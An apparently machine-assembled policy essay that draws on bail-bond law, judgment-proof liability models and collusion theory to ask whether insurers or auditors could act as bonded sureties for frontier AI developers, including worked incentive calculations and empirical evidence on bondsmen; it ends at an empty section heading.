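# Can insurers or auditors stand surety for frontier AI developers? Lessons from bail

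## What a surety is and how a bail bond works

A surety is a person or company that promises to pay a set sum if someone else fails to meet an obligation. The party that owes the obligation is called the principal, and the party it is owed to is the obligee, who can collect from the surety if the principal fails. Lenders, courts, customs offices and the owners of building projects accept such promises, usually as a written bond that caps what the surety may have to pay. This cap is called the bond amount. The earliest known contract of suretyship is on a Mesopotamian tablet from about 2750 BC.

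In the United States the most familiar surety is the bail bondsman. The principal is a defendant awaiting trial, the obligee is the court, and the obligation is to appear in court. An insurer or auditor might similarly vouch for the conduct of a company that builds the most capable AI models, and perhaps pay when the company breaks its obligations. How far the comparison holds depends on how a bail bond works, which involves more than the bondsman's promise.

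### A $6,000 bond

After an arrest, a judge can release the defendant on only a promise to return, keep the defendant in jail, or set bail. Tabarrok's *The Bounty Hunter's Pursuit of Justice* gives $6,000 as a typical bail amount, while Duffy and Hynes's *Asymmetric Subsidies and the Bail Crisis* (2021) puts the median nearer $10,000. If bail is $6,000, a defendant who has the money can deposit it and get it back at the end of the case. A defendant who doesn't can pay a bondsman a fee of about 10 percent, here $600, which the bondsman keeps whatever happens.

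In return, the bondsman promises to pay the court the full $6,000 if the defendant fails to appear in court. Under a surety bond, the bondsman doesn't pay the $6,000 at this stage, although Tabarrok describes him as putting up his own money. In *County of Los Angeles v. Financial Casualty & Surety, Inc* (2018), the Supreme Court of California described the bond as a contract between the surety and the government, under which the surety owes nothing until the defendant fails to appear.

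Before signing, the bondsman has the defendant fill out an application. According to Tabarrok, a typical one covers the defendant's home, employer, spouse, car and earlier arrests, and even the names of the children's schools. The bondsman also looks for a relative or friend to co-sign, and for collateral. A Baltimore bondsman told Tabarrok that the best collateral is the defendant's mother's house, because even men who don't fear him or the police are afraid of their mothers.

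The co-signer addresses a weakness in the arrangement. The defendant loses the $600 whether or not he comes to court, so the fee alone gives him no reason to come, a point that Duffy and Hynes take from earlier work by Ian Ayres and Joel Waldfogel. If only the bondsman stood to lose the $6,000, the defendant could run at the bondsman's expense. Economists call this moral hazard, which means taking less care because someone else will bear the loss. The usual remedy is an indemnity, a promise by the principal to repay the surety whatever it has to pay out. But many defendants are judgment-proof, meaning that they have too few assets to pay for the harm they might cause. The court needs a surety because a promise of $6,000 from someone who owns nothing is worthless, and the bondsman needs a co-signer, here the mother with her house, for the same reason.

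If the defendant attends every hearing, the court releases the surety from the bond, the collateral goes back to its owner, and the bondsman has earned $600.

If the defendant misses a hearing, the bondsman typically has 90 to 180 days to bring them back. In California, the court declares a forfeiture, an order that the surety pay, as soon as the defendant fails to appear without a sufficient excuse. If the defendant appears or returns to custody within 180 days, the court must cancel the forfeiture and release the surety. Otherwise it enters judgment for the full amount. Judges can extend the period for good cause. In the 2018 case, a defendant with a $110,000 bond missed a hearing on January 3, 2013. The bail agent won two extensions, the second lasting until late December. After it expired, the trial court entered judgment in January 2014 against the insurer behind the bond. The insurer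 then argued that no judge had specifically ordered the defendant to attend. Two lower courts ruled for the insurer, but the state's highest court ruled against it.

A surety can return a defendant to custody on time and still have to pay. In the Supreme Court of California's *People v. Indiana Lumbermens Mutual Ins* (2010), a bail agent had posted a $35,000 bond in March 2007 for Robert Laimbeer, who had repeatedly skipped court over driving charges. Laimbeer skipped again in April. In July, well within the 180 days, the agent handed him to the sheriff of a neighboring county. But when a defendant returns to custody outside the county of the case, the surety has to ask the court for release from the bond. Lumbermens, the insurer, did not ask until January 2008, and the justices held that the request had to come within the 180 days. In such cases, the January 2026 version of FindLaw's *California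 Code, Penal Code* allows a surety with good cause to file up to 20 days after the court mails notice of the judgment. Lumbermens filed 29 days after the judgment, so it might have been too late under that rule as well.

In both California cases, an insurance company owed the money. Bail bond firms are often small family businesses, and most sign bonds as agents of an insurer. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2017), a critic of the trade, reported that fewer than ten insurers underwrite a large majority of the roughly $14 billion in bail bonds that Americans take out each year. According to a companion ACLU toolkit (2017), the insurer typically takes about 10 percent of the agent's revenue and holds roughly another 10 percent in a "Build-Up Fund". On the $600 fee, that is $60 for the insurer and $60 in the fund, against a promise to pay $6,000. That price makes sense only if the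 insurer rarely pays, and Sawyer, of the Prison Policy Initiative, cites an investigation that put bail insurers' losses below 1 percent.

### The power to seize the defendant

The classic statement of a bail surety's powers is in the U.S. Supreme Court's 1873 decision *Taylor v. Taintor*. The Court wrote that a defendant who gives bail passes into the custody of his sureties, whose control is "a continuance of the original imprisonment". They may seize him whenever they choose, without a new warrant, and hold him until they can hand him over. They may also follow him into another state and, if necessary, break into his house.

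In the case itself, the court used that passage to explain why the sureties had to pay, though people usually quote it only for the powers it describes. Edward McGuire, whom Connecticut had charged with grand larceny, was released on an $8,000 bond in 1866 and went home to New York. Officers there arrested him at the request of Maine, which wanted him for an earlier burglary that the sureties knew nothing about. Maine tried him and sentenced him to fifteen years. The sureties argued that they could not produce a man imprisoned by another state. The majority answered that they had no excuse, because they had the power to prevent the default. They had let McGuire leave Connecticut, had failed to notice his arrest, and had never asked New York to return him to them, so the majority blamed the default on their own "supineness and neglect". Someone had given the sureties $8,000 to cover their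 risk, but the court held that this did not change what they owed.

The power has limits today. A bounty hunter (the person who chases fugitives for a bondsman, sometimes the bondsman himself) can be prosecuted for using unreasonable force or for mistakenly entering the home of someone who has not jumped bail. A surety can also use this power to end its own liability. Under Justia's *California Code, Penal Code Section 1300-1304* (2010), it may surrender the defendant at any time before forfeiture, so a bondsman who loses confidence in a customer can send the customer back to jail.

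### From relatives to companies

These powers are odd for a business to hold, and they date from a time when sureties were not businesses. In medieval England a defendant might wait months for a traveling judge, and the sheriff would release him to a brother or friend who guaranteed his return. Tabarrok writes that if the accused vanished, the surety at first took his place and was judged as the offender. Duffy and Hynes say only that this may have happened. In the eighteenth century "the bail" meant the sureties themselves, not a sum of money. The jurist William Blackstone described the defendant as remaining in their "friendly custody," and another writer of the period called them jailers of the defendant's own choosing.

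Friends and relatives had good reason to watch the defendant but little reason to volunteer as sureties until sureties were paid. According to Tabarrok, commercial sureties were the norm in the United States by the end of the nineteenth century, though four states have since outlawed them and only the Philippines has a similar system. Tabarrok considers the move to commercial sureties an improvement because a paid surety has reasons both to get the defendant out and to bring him back. Duffy and Hynes are less happy with how the law developed alongside it. Judges gradually dropped the idea that a surety had custody of the defendant, along with an old English rule against repaying bail sureties, and in 1912 Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes described the surety's obligation as "impersonal and wholly pecuniary". Duffy and Hynes think a surety should judge whether the defendant is a safe risk, take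 some responsibility for him after release, and pay if he flees, whereas on Holmes's view the government needs only the payment.

### Surety, insurer and auditor

A bail insurer is an insurance company, but it does not act as an ordinary insurer when it backs a bail bond. An auditor also vouches for other people's conduct, but its role differs from both an ordinary insurer's and a bail insurer's.

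| Role | What it undertakes | Who bears the loss in the end |
|---|---|---|
| Surety | To pay the obligee, up to the bond amount, if the principal fails | The principal, who owes repayment, as far as the principal can pay |
| Insurer | To pay for losses that the policy covers | The insurer, out of premiums from many customers |
| Auditor | To examine the client and give an opinion | Whoever suffers it; the auditor normally guarantees nothing |

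An insurer expects some customers to have accidents and sets its premiums to cover the losses. A surety tries to pick only principals who will not fail, and its fee is closer to a charge for lending its good name. An auditor may have to pay damages for its own careless work, but it does not promise anything about the client's behavior. "Guarantor" is a useful word for all three because it covers any third party that vouches for another's compliance, whether or not it backs that with money.

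Construction uses the other common kind of surety, the performance bond, which differs from bail in what happens when the principal fails. *Network and Risk Analysis of Surety Bonds* (Broderick, Jadbabaie and colleagues, 2025) describes the contractor as the principal and the project's owner as the obligee. Say a city hires a builder to put up a school and the builder goes bankrupt halfway through. The surety must then get the school finished, for instance by bringing in a replacement, or compensate the city up to the bond amount. Afterwards it can pursue the builder for repayment, though a bankrupt builder will have little to repay it with. In the United States, laws such as the Miller Act of 1935 require such bonds on many public contracts, and Broderick and colleagues cite more than $21 billion in claims between 1990 and 1997.

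They also found that sureties may misjudge the risk by looking at contractors one at a time. In their model, a firm's chance of failing is a weighted mix of its own risk score and the share of its projects that depend on subcontractors who have just failed. With an insurer's data on a network of about 30,000 organizations, the expected exposure was only about 2 percent higher than under the usual method, which treats failures as independent, but the model gave more weight to the very large losses that can bankrupt a surety.

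### Fitting the parts to an AI developer

None of these authors or courts was writing about AI companies, so what follows is an analogy, and parts of it are loose. The principal would be a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The obligee would be the state, acting for the public, because most people a dangerous model might hurt have no contract with its developer. An insurer is the natural surety because it has the capital to pay. An auditor could be the surety only if it put money behind its opinion.

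The first weakness in the analogy is that a developer without a surety carries on as before, whereas a defendant without one often stays in jail, which is why defendants use bondsmen. For a bond to matter, a government would have to create a similar consequence for developers, for example by barring companies without a bond from training or releasing models above some level of capability.

A bond for an AI developer would need an equivalent of failing to appear in court. This could be breaking a safety rule, such as a duty to run specified tests before releasing a model, or it could be causing harm. A missed court date is unusually easy to verify, because the time is set and the judge can see whether the defendant is there. A broken safety rule comes closer to that than harm does, provided that the rule is precise and somebody outside the company can check it. Under such a rule, the surety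 would have to pay even if nobody had yet been hurt. Harm is harder to use as a trigger because it can surface years later, its cause can be in dispute, and it can be far larger than any bond. It also has no real counterpart in the California cases, where the surety's liability depended on whether the defendant came to court, not on what the defendant did in the meantime.

The choice of trigger also affects whether the surety can recover what it pays out. Ordinary insurance creates moral hazard, because a developer that knows its insurer will pay has less reason to be careful. A surety bond reduces this problem because the developer must repay the surety. But suppose a developer with $50 billion in assets causes $500 billion of harm. It cannot pay for nine-tenths of the damage, and a surety that has paid out on a $1 billion bond must compete with the other creditors for repayment. In a disaster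 of that size, the surety is in practice an insurer. If the bond instead paid a fixed penalty of a few million dollars for breaking a rule, the surety could expect the developer to repay it.

Finally, a bail surety can be released from the bond by returning a fugitive defendant to custody. A surety for an AI developer might similarly be released if, within a grace period, it got the company to withdraw a model from service, go back to an earlier version, halt a training run, or complete the tests it had skipped. This would work better when the developer has broken a rule than when it has caused harm. Recapture puts the court roughly back where it was before the defendant ran, but withdrawing a model does not undo damage already done, and nobody can recall a model once outsiders have copies.

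An insurer also has no equivalent of the bondsman's power, described in *Taylor v. Taintor*, to seize a customer. It cannot enter a data center and shut down the machines unless a contract or statute allows it. It can cancel the cover, which resembles a bondsman surrendering a customer before forfeiture. But a surrendered customer goes back to jail, while a developer that loses its cover has to stop only if the law forbids it to operate uninsured.

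## When a guarantor monitors, neglects its duty or takes the principal's side

A surety with the legal power to shut down a data center might still leave it running. Watching a developer costs money, and acting against one can lose the surety a customer, so it will use its powers only if it stands to lose enough by not using them. Its potential loss depends on the terms of the bond and how reliably the state collects. Harm beyond the bond amount doesn't add to that loss, so it gives the surety no further reason to act.

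### The surety's stake

Call the bond amount *B*. Let *q* be the chance that the state actually collects it after the developer fails, and *r* the share that the surety then recovers from the developer under its indemnity. When the developer fails, the surety can expect to lose

*S* = *q*(1 − *r*)*B*

which is its effective stake. Before any failure, its expected loss is *S* multiplied by the chance of failure. If a safety measure lowers that chance by one percentage point, the surety gains 1 percent of *S*, and it will pay for the measure only if the price is lower than that. The public gains 1 percent of *H*, the full harm that a failure would do.

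Suppose the bond amount is $1 billion, the state collects half the time, the surety recovers 60 percent, and a failure would do $20 billion of harm. (These numbers, like all the later ones about bonds for AI developers, are illustrations, not estimates.) The surety's stake is then $200 million. An outside test of a new model costs $5 million and lowers the chance of failure by one percentage point, which saves the surety an expected $2 million and the public an expected $200 million. The surety therefore doesn't buy the test, even though it is worth forty times its price to the public.

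The surety under-monitors here without acting in bad faith. It correctly calculates that the test isn't worth buying, because its stake is only 1 percent of the harm. The test would be worth buying if the stake exceeded $500 million, which would take a bond of more than $2.5 billion with *q* and *r* unchanged. Perfect collection alone would raise the stake only to $400 million. Abolishing the indemnity alone would raise it to exactly $500 million, where the surety breaks even. A $1 billion bond would be enough if the state always collected and the surety recovered less than half of what it paid.

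A surety can also reduce its expected loss without making anyone safer. If a 5 percent chance of failure gives an expected loss of $10 million, lawyers who cut the chance of collection (*q*) from 50 to 40 percent save the surety $2 million, as much as the test does. Extra collateral that raises recovery from 60 to 70 percent saves it $2.5 million. The bail insurer that argued in California's highest court that no judge had specifically ordered the defendant to attend was trying to lower *q*. Tuch (2017), in *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability*, lists the same behavior among the known flaws of making law firms, investment banks and accountants liable for their clients' wrongs, since they may put more effort into escaping liability than into preventing the wrong.

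### Indemnity cuts both ways

Forbidding indemnity would increase the surety's stake, but it would reduce the developer's by the same amount, because the developer pays whatever the surety recovers. In the example, the expected payout after a failure is $500 million, of which the surety bears $200 million and the developer $300 million. The test therefore saves the surety $2 million and the developer $3 million. The surety would bear the whole $500 million without indemnity, and the developer would bear it all with perfect indemnity. However they divide the loss, the test saves them $5 million in total, so that is the most they would pay for it together. At that price, with the loss split as in the example, neither would buy it alone.

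Indemnity thus shifts some of the incentive to take care from the surety to the company that builds the model, where it usually does the most good. Similarly, a mortgage on a mother's house gives the bondsman less reason to chase her son but gives the son more reason to appear in court. This works only while the developer can pay, since *r* falls toward zero if a disaster ruins the company. A bond would also add little for a developer with $50 billion in assets if courts would reliably make it pay for all $20 billion of harm, because it would already have every reason to buy the test. A surety is most useful where the harm could exceed the developer's assets, or where victims would struggle to win in court.

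### When the developer cannot pay for the harm

The basic theory of such cases comes from the economist Steven Shavell (1986), who argued in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that someone with $30,000 in assets will treat a $100,000 accident liability exactly like a $30,000 one. Such people are too quick to take up dangerous activities and too careless once they have. They also have little reason to insure, because seven-tenths of the premium for full cover would go toward the $70,000 they could never have paid anyway.

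The problem is milder under a negligence rule, where the injurer pays only if he failed to take proper care. Suppose a developer with $50 billion in assets might do $500 billion of harm, and a $700 million precaution would lower the chance of this from 2 percent to 1 percent. If the developer is liable whether or not it takes the precaution, the precaution saves it an expected 1 percent of $50 billion, or $500 million, so it won't take it. If it is liable only when it skips the precaution, taking it removes the entire 2 percent risk of losing $50 billion, which saves an expected $1 billion, so it will. This is another argument for a bond that the state can collect when the developer breaks a precise safety rule, rather than one that depends on harm alone.

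The more familiar remedy is compulsory insurance. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) gives the example of a person with $100,000 who has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, lowering that chance by a tenth of a percentage point is worth $100 to him. If he has to carry $500,000 of cover, and the insurer sets the premium according to how careful he is, the same improvement takes $500 off his premium. That saving is five times as large, but still half of the $1,000 the improvement is worth to society.

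If an insurer can't observe how careful an insured person is, that person pays the same premium however he behaves, and insurance makes him less careful in one of two ways. If he could have paid for an accident himself, the insurer now pays for him, which is ordinary moral hazard. If he couldn't, the premium reduces what he has left to lose. Someone with $200,000 who faces $1 million of liability loses everything in an accident, even with $500,000 of cover. After spending perhaps $30,000 on the premium, he has only $170,000 to lose, and so less reason to be careful.

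In Shavell's 1986 paper, when the law requires full cover, insurers' customers take exactly the right amount of care if insurers can observe it, and none if they can't. Shavell gives the example of an electric utility worth $200 million that must hold a $1 billion policy for its nuclear plant. If the insurer cannot tell how well the utility trains its operators, the utility may skimp on training, because the policy covers losses that would otherwise have put its own $200 million at risk.

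A government could instead require a minimum level of assets. Suppose an accident does 100 units of harm, and spending 2.49 units on care lowers its chance from 15 to 10 percent. Someone with assets of 50 saves 2.50 by taking care, which is just enough to make him do it. Someone with assets of 20 saves only 1, so he doesn't take care. A minimum of 50 would keep the poorer person out without affecting the richer one. An insurance requirement would have to be about 87 to keep the poorer person out, and the richer one would then have to buy cover too. The premium would leave him with about 46, so care would save him only about 2.3 and he would stop taking it. An asset requirement may therefore do better than compulsory insurance when insurers cannot observe care. Shavell proves that when they can observe it, the best insurance requirement always beats the best asset requirement.

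These models concern individuals whose care changes the chance of an accident, not its size. *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals* (Kim and Koh, 2019) reworks the 2005 model for people whose care changes the size, and finds that a complete ban on those who cannot pay may be best. An AI developer's precautions could have either effect, since testing makes a failure less likely and a fast shutdown makes it smaller. Shavell thinks such requirements for companies tend to do harm when the likely victims are a firm's own customers, because customers who know of the danger will pay less for the product. When the victims are strangers, as most people at risk from a dangerous model would be, full compulsory cover is desirable if insurers can observe care. Companies can borrow against future profits to pay the premium, so the requirement need not drive out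 worthwhile firms.

But in Shavell's models an insurer either observes care at no cost or cannot observe it at all. The surety in the bond example could have paid $5 million to observe the developer but chose not to. Compulsory cover may therefore have the bad effect even where inspection is possible, because the insurer's stake is too small to justify it. How hard insurers try to monitor partly determines whether insurance makes an industry safer on balance, which *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) calls a "net regulatory effect".

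### When silence pays better than reporting

Now suppose the surety does look and finds a serious fault that the developer refuses to fix before launch. If the surety reports the fault to the government, the developer will take its business elsewhere, and the surety will lose $150 million in future profits. If the surety stays silent, the chance of failure rises by ten percentage points. With $200 million at stake, that adds $20 million to its expected losses. The surety therefore stays silent, even though its silence costs the public an expected $2 billion.

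A surety is captured when it serves the company it should be checking. Unlike a surety that monitors too little, a captured one knows about the fault and keeps quiet. It will report honestly only if the extra expected loss from silence exceeds the value of the account, which here requires a stake of more than $1.5 billion. A $1 billion bond can't provide that at any values of *q* and *r*, because the stake can't exceed the bond.

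| Bond amount *B* | Chance of collection *q* | Share recovered *r* | Stake *S* | Buys the $5 million test? | Reports the fault? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 0.5 | 0.6 | $200 million | No | No |
| $1 billion | 1 | 0.6 | $400 million | No | No |
| $1 billion | 0.5 | 0 | $500 million | Breaks even | No |
| $3 billion | 0.5 | 0.6 | $600 million | Yes | No |
| $1 billion | 1 | 0 | $1 billion | Yes | No |
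| $2 billion | 1 | 0.2 | $1.6 billion | Yes | Yes |
| $8 billion | 0.5 | 0.6 | $1.6 billion | Yes | Yes |

A surety with a stake between $500 million and $1.5 billion would pay for a test but withhold a bad result. A government could also try to keep the developer from punishing the surety by leaving. The surety would then not risk losing the account, and a stake of $200 million would be more than enough.

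The standard model of such deals comes from the economist Jean Tirole. His *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985 working paper, published 1986) describes an employer, a supervisor and a worker. Tirole calls the employer the "principal", but in suretyship the employer is the obligee and the worker is the principal. The worker makes parts, some of them faulty. The supervisor checks a sample and reports the number of faults to the employer, but he can always report fewer than he found. If there are no secret payments, the employer can get the truth by paying the supervisor a flat wage, so that he gains nothing by lying, and docking the worker's pay for faults.

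Hidden payments between the supervisor and the worker ruin this arrangement, because the two then do best by sending whichever report brings in the most money and splitting it. In Tirole's example, the supervisor becomes worthless to the employer, who would not hire one at any wage. The payment is usually a favor rather than cash. A developer could reward a surety or an auditor by renewing its contract, for example. As evidence that supervisors do side with the people under them, Tirole cites the sociologist Michel Crozier, who found that foremen in a Paris accounting office and the French state tobacco monopoly mostly protected their workers.

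Tirole's reasoning implies that indemnity does not protect the bond against collusion, because it only moves money between the guarantor and the developer. Leaving aside lawsuits against the developer, silence costs the two together 10 percent of the $500 million expected payout, or $50 million, whatever *r* is. If launching on time is worth more than that to the developer, the two can strike a bargain that leaves both better off and the public worse off.

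Tirole's model includes a remedy for side deals between supervisor and worker, and it is the best theoretical argument for a surety over an auditor on a flat fee. If the employer eventually sees an outcome that reflects the true quality of the parts, he can tie the supervisor's pay to it, which gives the supervisor a reason to "put the screws on" the worker. In the limiting case, a supervisor who bears the whole result and doesn't mind the risk has nothing to gain from a side deal. A bond likewise ties a guarantor's money to the outcome, though in the example the guarantor has only $200 million at stake against a $20 billion harm.

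Kessler (2000), in *On Monitoring and Collusion in Hierarchies*, showed that collusion costs the employer nothing extra if the supervisor monitors effort and reports "hard" information, which in this literature usually means evidence he can withhold but not forge. Tamper-proof records of a developer's safety tests would be closer to hard information than an inspector's opinion of its safety culture. Shorter relationships between monitors and developers may also help limit collusion, because a long relationship makes it easier for the two sides to trust each other to return favors. Tirole thinks this is one reason organizations hire outside consultants and governments keep moving their officials around.

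It can be hard to tell whether a guarantor that fails to monitor is colluding with its customer or just saving money. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) extends Tirole's model to cases where the worker pays the supervisor in advance not to monitor. A surety that skips the $5 million test may be doing its customer a favor, or it may be saving $5 million. Either way, an investigator would find no suppressed report, because the test was never run.

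### Gatekeepers who post no bond

An auditor has no bond to forfeit, but it can withhold its signature. The legal scholar Reinier Kraakman used the term "gatekeeper liability" for liability on private parties who can disrupt misconduct by refusing to cooperate with the wrongdoer. *Gatekeepers* (Kraakman, 1986) describes the wider practice of making third parties liable as enlisting a wrongdoer's associates as "de facto cops on the beat", and gives the example of accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud. A bondsman who turns away a risky defendant is also a gatekeeper. An auditor's refusal is effective only if the developer needs a signature to launch its model and can't get one from another auditor.

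The same formula gives a gatekeeper's stake if the bond amount is replaced by the damages it might owe, and *q* by the chance that somebody wins a case against it. That chance can be small. *Compliance Gatekeepers* (2024), a study of the outside experts whom companies hire to help them comply with the law, criticizes courts' use of *in pari delicto* ("in equal fault"), a doctrine that blocks claims against such experts for negligence or breach of contract. It also proposes that prosecutors stop giving companies credit for hiring experts unless those experts face a real threat of liability, or at least have to work in the open. Tuch adds that several gatekeepers often work on the same large transaction, which can leave gaps between them.

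*Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024) simulates a market of 50 auditors and 50 AI companies in which the government pays the auditors. Good auditing costs more than it earns, and the companies can tell good auditors from bad ones but the government can't. Paying auditors for each violation they find fails because companies follow the rules when they face a good auditor, who then finds nothing and earns nothing. Paying every auditor a flat amount also fails, because bad auditing remains more profitable. The paper recommends that the government pay every auditor except those it finds to have missed something they should have caught. This is in effect a small bond, with the auditor's own pay as the bond amount. Like a bond, it works only if the government itself watches the market closely enough to discover what the auditors missed.

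### When guarantors write the rules

Both *B* and *q* depend on the law. Legislators decide how large a bond must be, and legislators and courts decide how long the state has to collect and what excuses a surety may offer. If guarantors persuade them to set these terms for the guarantors' benefit, the guarantors have captured the rule-makers. This can happen even if every surety follows the rules and no developer has done anyone a favor. Tirole's list of three-level hierarchies includes voters, their government and a regulated firm, as well as a bank, its auditor and the company it is taking over. The same kind of side deal can arise in each.

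Guarantors sometimes want strict rules. Trout notes that some insurers have lobbied for stricter regulation of the activities they insure, since fewer accidents mean fewer claims. A surety with a large stake might well press for strict safety rules for developers but lenient rules for collecting what it owes. Auditors sell inspections, so they gain from any law that makes inspections compulsory, even if the inspections find nothing.

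For a surety, lobbying has one advantage over monitoring, which is that it can affect every bond at once. Suppose the industry has written ten of the $1 billion bonds, each with a 5 percent chance of failure. After accounting for the chance of collection, its expected losses are $100 million, so a change in the law that halves that chance saves it $50 million. With bonds of $8 billion, large enough in the example to make a surety report the fault, the same change would save $400 million. The larger bonds therefore also give the industry eight times as much reason to get the law changed.

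## Do bail bondsmen monitor defendants, and do they pay?

Commercial sureties have backed American defendants for more than a century, so this reasoning can be checked against a long record. Economists have compared how often defendants with and without a bondsman come to court, and their findings are fairly favorable to bondsmen. Reporters and county auditors have looked into whether sureties pay when defendants fail to appear, and the auditors' findings are unfavorable.

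### What a bondsman does for the fee

By the time a defendant leaves jail, the bondsman has an application form, usually a co-signer and often some collateral. His monitoring after that mostly takes little effort. *The Fugitive* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2004) reports that bondsmen often remind defendants of their court dates, and also remind the defendant's mother if she has co-signed. Some also make clients check in from time to time.

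A bondsman who loses confidence in a client can try to withdraw from the bond. In Texas, he files an affidavit with the court, and a warrant is issued before the hearing, which gives him a chance to return the defendant to jail in time. If the defendant still gets away, the bondsman can present the affidavit at the forfeiture hearing and ask not to pay, according to *The link between bond forfeiture and pretrial release mechanism* (Clipper, Morris and Russell-Kaplan, 2017).

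When a client vanishes, the bondsman usually presses the co-signers first. Clipper and colleagues describe bounty hunters as a last resort and fairly rare. The bondsman can also look for leads in the client's application form. One bondsman told Helland and Tabarrok that the first three digits of a Social Security number show which state issued it, which may expose a lie about where the defendant was born and suggest where he has family. Police could do the same work, but they seldom have time. In 1999 Baltimore had 54,000 unserved arrest warrants, and one defendant in Cincinnati had 33 outstanding against him.

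### Who comes to court, and who comes back

To test whether this works, the economists Helland and Tabarrok used Justice Department records of felony defendants from 1988 to 1996, drawn from about 40 jurisdictions representing the country's 75 most populous counties. They compared surety bonds with three other kinds of release. A defendant released on his "own recognizance" only promises to return. With a "deposit bond," he pays up to 10 percent of the bail amount directly to the court and owes the rest if he doesn't appear. With a cash bond, he pays the court the full amount himself.

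In the raw figures, 17 percent of defendants on surety bonds missed court at least once, against 26 percent of those on their own recognizance. But judges don't assign these releases at random, so the gap might only reflect differences between the defendants who get each kind. Helland and Tabarrok used propensity-score matching to address this. They estimated how likely each defendant was to get each kind of release, based on charge, criminal record, earlier missed court dates, age, sex, county and year. They then paired each defendant on a surety bond with someone who had been almost exactly as likely to get one but had left jail some other way. If the pairs are alike in everything else that matters, any remaining difference is the effect of the surety bond.

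| Kind of release | Missed court at least once | Of those, still missing after a year | Still missing, as a share of everyone released | Matched effect of a surety bond on missing court | Matched effect of a surety bond on staying missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surety bond | 17% | 21% | about 3.5% | | |
| Cash bond | 20% | 40% | about 8% | +1.7 points (not significant) | −25.6 points |
| Deposit bond | 21% | 33% | about 7% | −3.9 points | −15.5 points |
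| Own recognizance | 26% | 32% | about 8% | −7.3 points | −17 points |

(The fourth column is arithmetic on the raw rates. The last two come from the matched pairs.)

Surety defendants were 7.3 percentage points, or 28 percent, less likely to miss court than similar people released on their own recognizance. The difference was larger among defendants who had missed a hearing. Those with a bondsman were about half as likely to still be missing a year later, and the difference began to appear within a week of the hearing. After 200 days, the share of surety defendants still at large was 20 to 30 percentage points lower than under the other kinds of release.

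Helland and Tabarrok credit bounty hunters with the faster return of fugitives on surety bonds. Their data don't quite show this, because they record when a defendant came back but not who brought him. They rely on estimates that bounty hunters catch 25,000 to 35,000 fugitives a year, which would be nearly all the fugitives on surety bonds. Local counts suggest a much smaller share. *All profit, no risk* (Sawyer, 2022) reports that in Salt Lake County in 2015, bail agents returned only 13 percent of the 928 surety defendants who had missed court, and the police returned the rest. One county may not represent the country, and bounty hunters sometimes find a fugitive and tip off the police, who make the arrest. Still, if Salt Lake County is at all typical, bondsmen speed up the return of fugitives mostly by means other than catching them. Much of the effect could come from co-signers who know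 where the defendant is and could lose their homes if he doesn't return.

### Who gets a bondsman in the first place

Matching can only balance traits that researchers can observe. Helland and Tabarrok list eight factors judges may consider when setting bail, but their data cover only three: the charge, the criminal record and earlier failures to appear. They had no data on the strength of the evidence or on the defendant's family, job, money and ties to the area. Bondsmen ask about most of these on their application forms. A defendant with a steady job and a mother willing to pledge her house is more likely to find a bondsman, but he might well have come to court without one.

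One of several checks on whether surety defendants are simply a more reliable group uses new arrests. Defendants whom the police arrested again before trial missed court 43 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for the others, so if surety defendants were more reliable, the police should have arrested fewer of them. In the matched samples, surety defendants were arrested again no less often than those on deposit bonds or their own recognizance, and their rate of new arrests was 4.5 percentage points higher than that of defendants who had paid cash. This is some evidence that they were not a more reliable group. But a defendant whose mother has pledged her house as collateral may have a stronger reason to attend a hearing than to stop stealing cars. If so, new arrests would not reveal the trait that affects attendance.

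The arrest figures may also mean that bondsmen improve court attendance but do little to prevent crime, for which they don't usually have to pay. A surety for an AI developer might have similarly narrow incentives. If the bond covered only a duty to run certain tests, the surety would have reason to make sure the company ran them but little reason to care what else it did.

Another check compares defendants whom judges released on their own recognizance and who were then arrested on a second charge. Some were released the same way again, while others got a surety bond. A bondsman who brings a client back on the second charge also brings him back on the first. Of the 191 people without a bondsman, 8 percent became fugitives on the first charge. Of the 134 with one, 1.49 percent did, or two people, according to the paper's table (the text says 1.9 percent). That is a small number of fugitives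 to base a conclusion on, and bondsmen had still chosen those 134 clients.

Helland and Tabarrok's most convincing check is probably one they mention only in a footnote. When jails are overcrowded, judges release more people on their own recognizance, for reasons that have little to do with the defendants. Using only this variation, they again found that surety bonds reduced the number of fugitives. That effect therefore looks fairly solid. The effect on attendance is smaller, and the bondsmen's choice of clients could explain more of it.

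Duffy and Hynes, who defend commercial bail, consider that choice a service in itself. They argue that the state wants safe defendants out of jail and risky ones in it, so a bondsman who is good at telling them apart would be useful even if he never checked on anyone afterwards. People often complain that private firms "skim the cream" by taking the easy customers and leaving the hard ones to the government, but Duffy and Hynes reply that this sorting is the purpose of bail.

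They add that a bondsman who loses some clients can be better than one who loses none. In their example, jail costs $2,000 per defendant and each flight costs the government $10,000. One bondsman spends $1,900 per client and never loses any. Another spends $500 and loses 10 percent, so he pays out an average of $1,000 per client. The second bondsman's total cost is $1,500 per client, so he can outbid the first, and society is better off. A guarantor that lets some failures through may therefore be spending the right amount on monitoring, as long as it pays the full cost of each failure.

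This defense works only if bondsmen choose clients by their risk of flight. Sawyer argues that they choose by wealth, and refuse defendants whose families couldn't cover the loss, even those likely to come to court. One New York bondsman who worked this way reported a single default in two years. Enough collateral shifts almost all of a bondsman's financial risk to the defendant's family.

Some evidence suggests that bondsmen pay attention to flight risk. Ian Ayres and Joel Waldfogel studied bail in New Haven, Connecticut, in 1990 and found that judges set higher bail for Black defendants than for white ones, but bondsmen charged Black men rates almost 19 percent lower. The likely explanation is that judges had set bail too high for the actual risk of flight, and that bondsmen competing for business noticed and charged less. Bondsmen probably consider both the defendant's reliability and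 the collateral, such as his mother's house.

None of these writers discusses AI, but the argument for selective acceptance is somewhat weaker for frontier developers, because there are only a few of them, while a bondsman can choose among thousands of defendants. A surety that cared mainly about getting its money back would also favor the developer with the most assets, which may not have the safest models.

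### The defendant's own money

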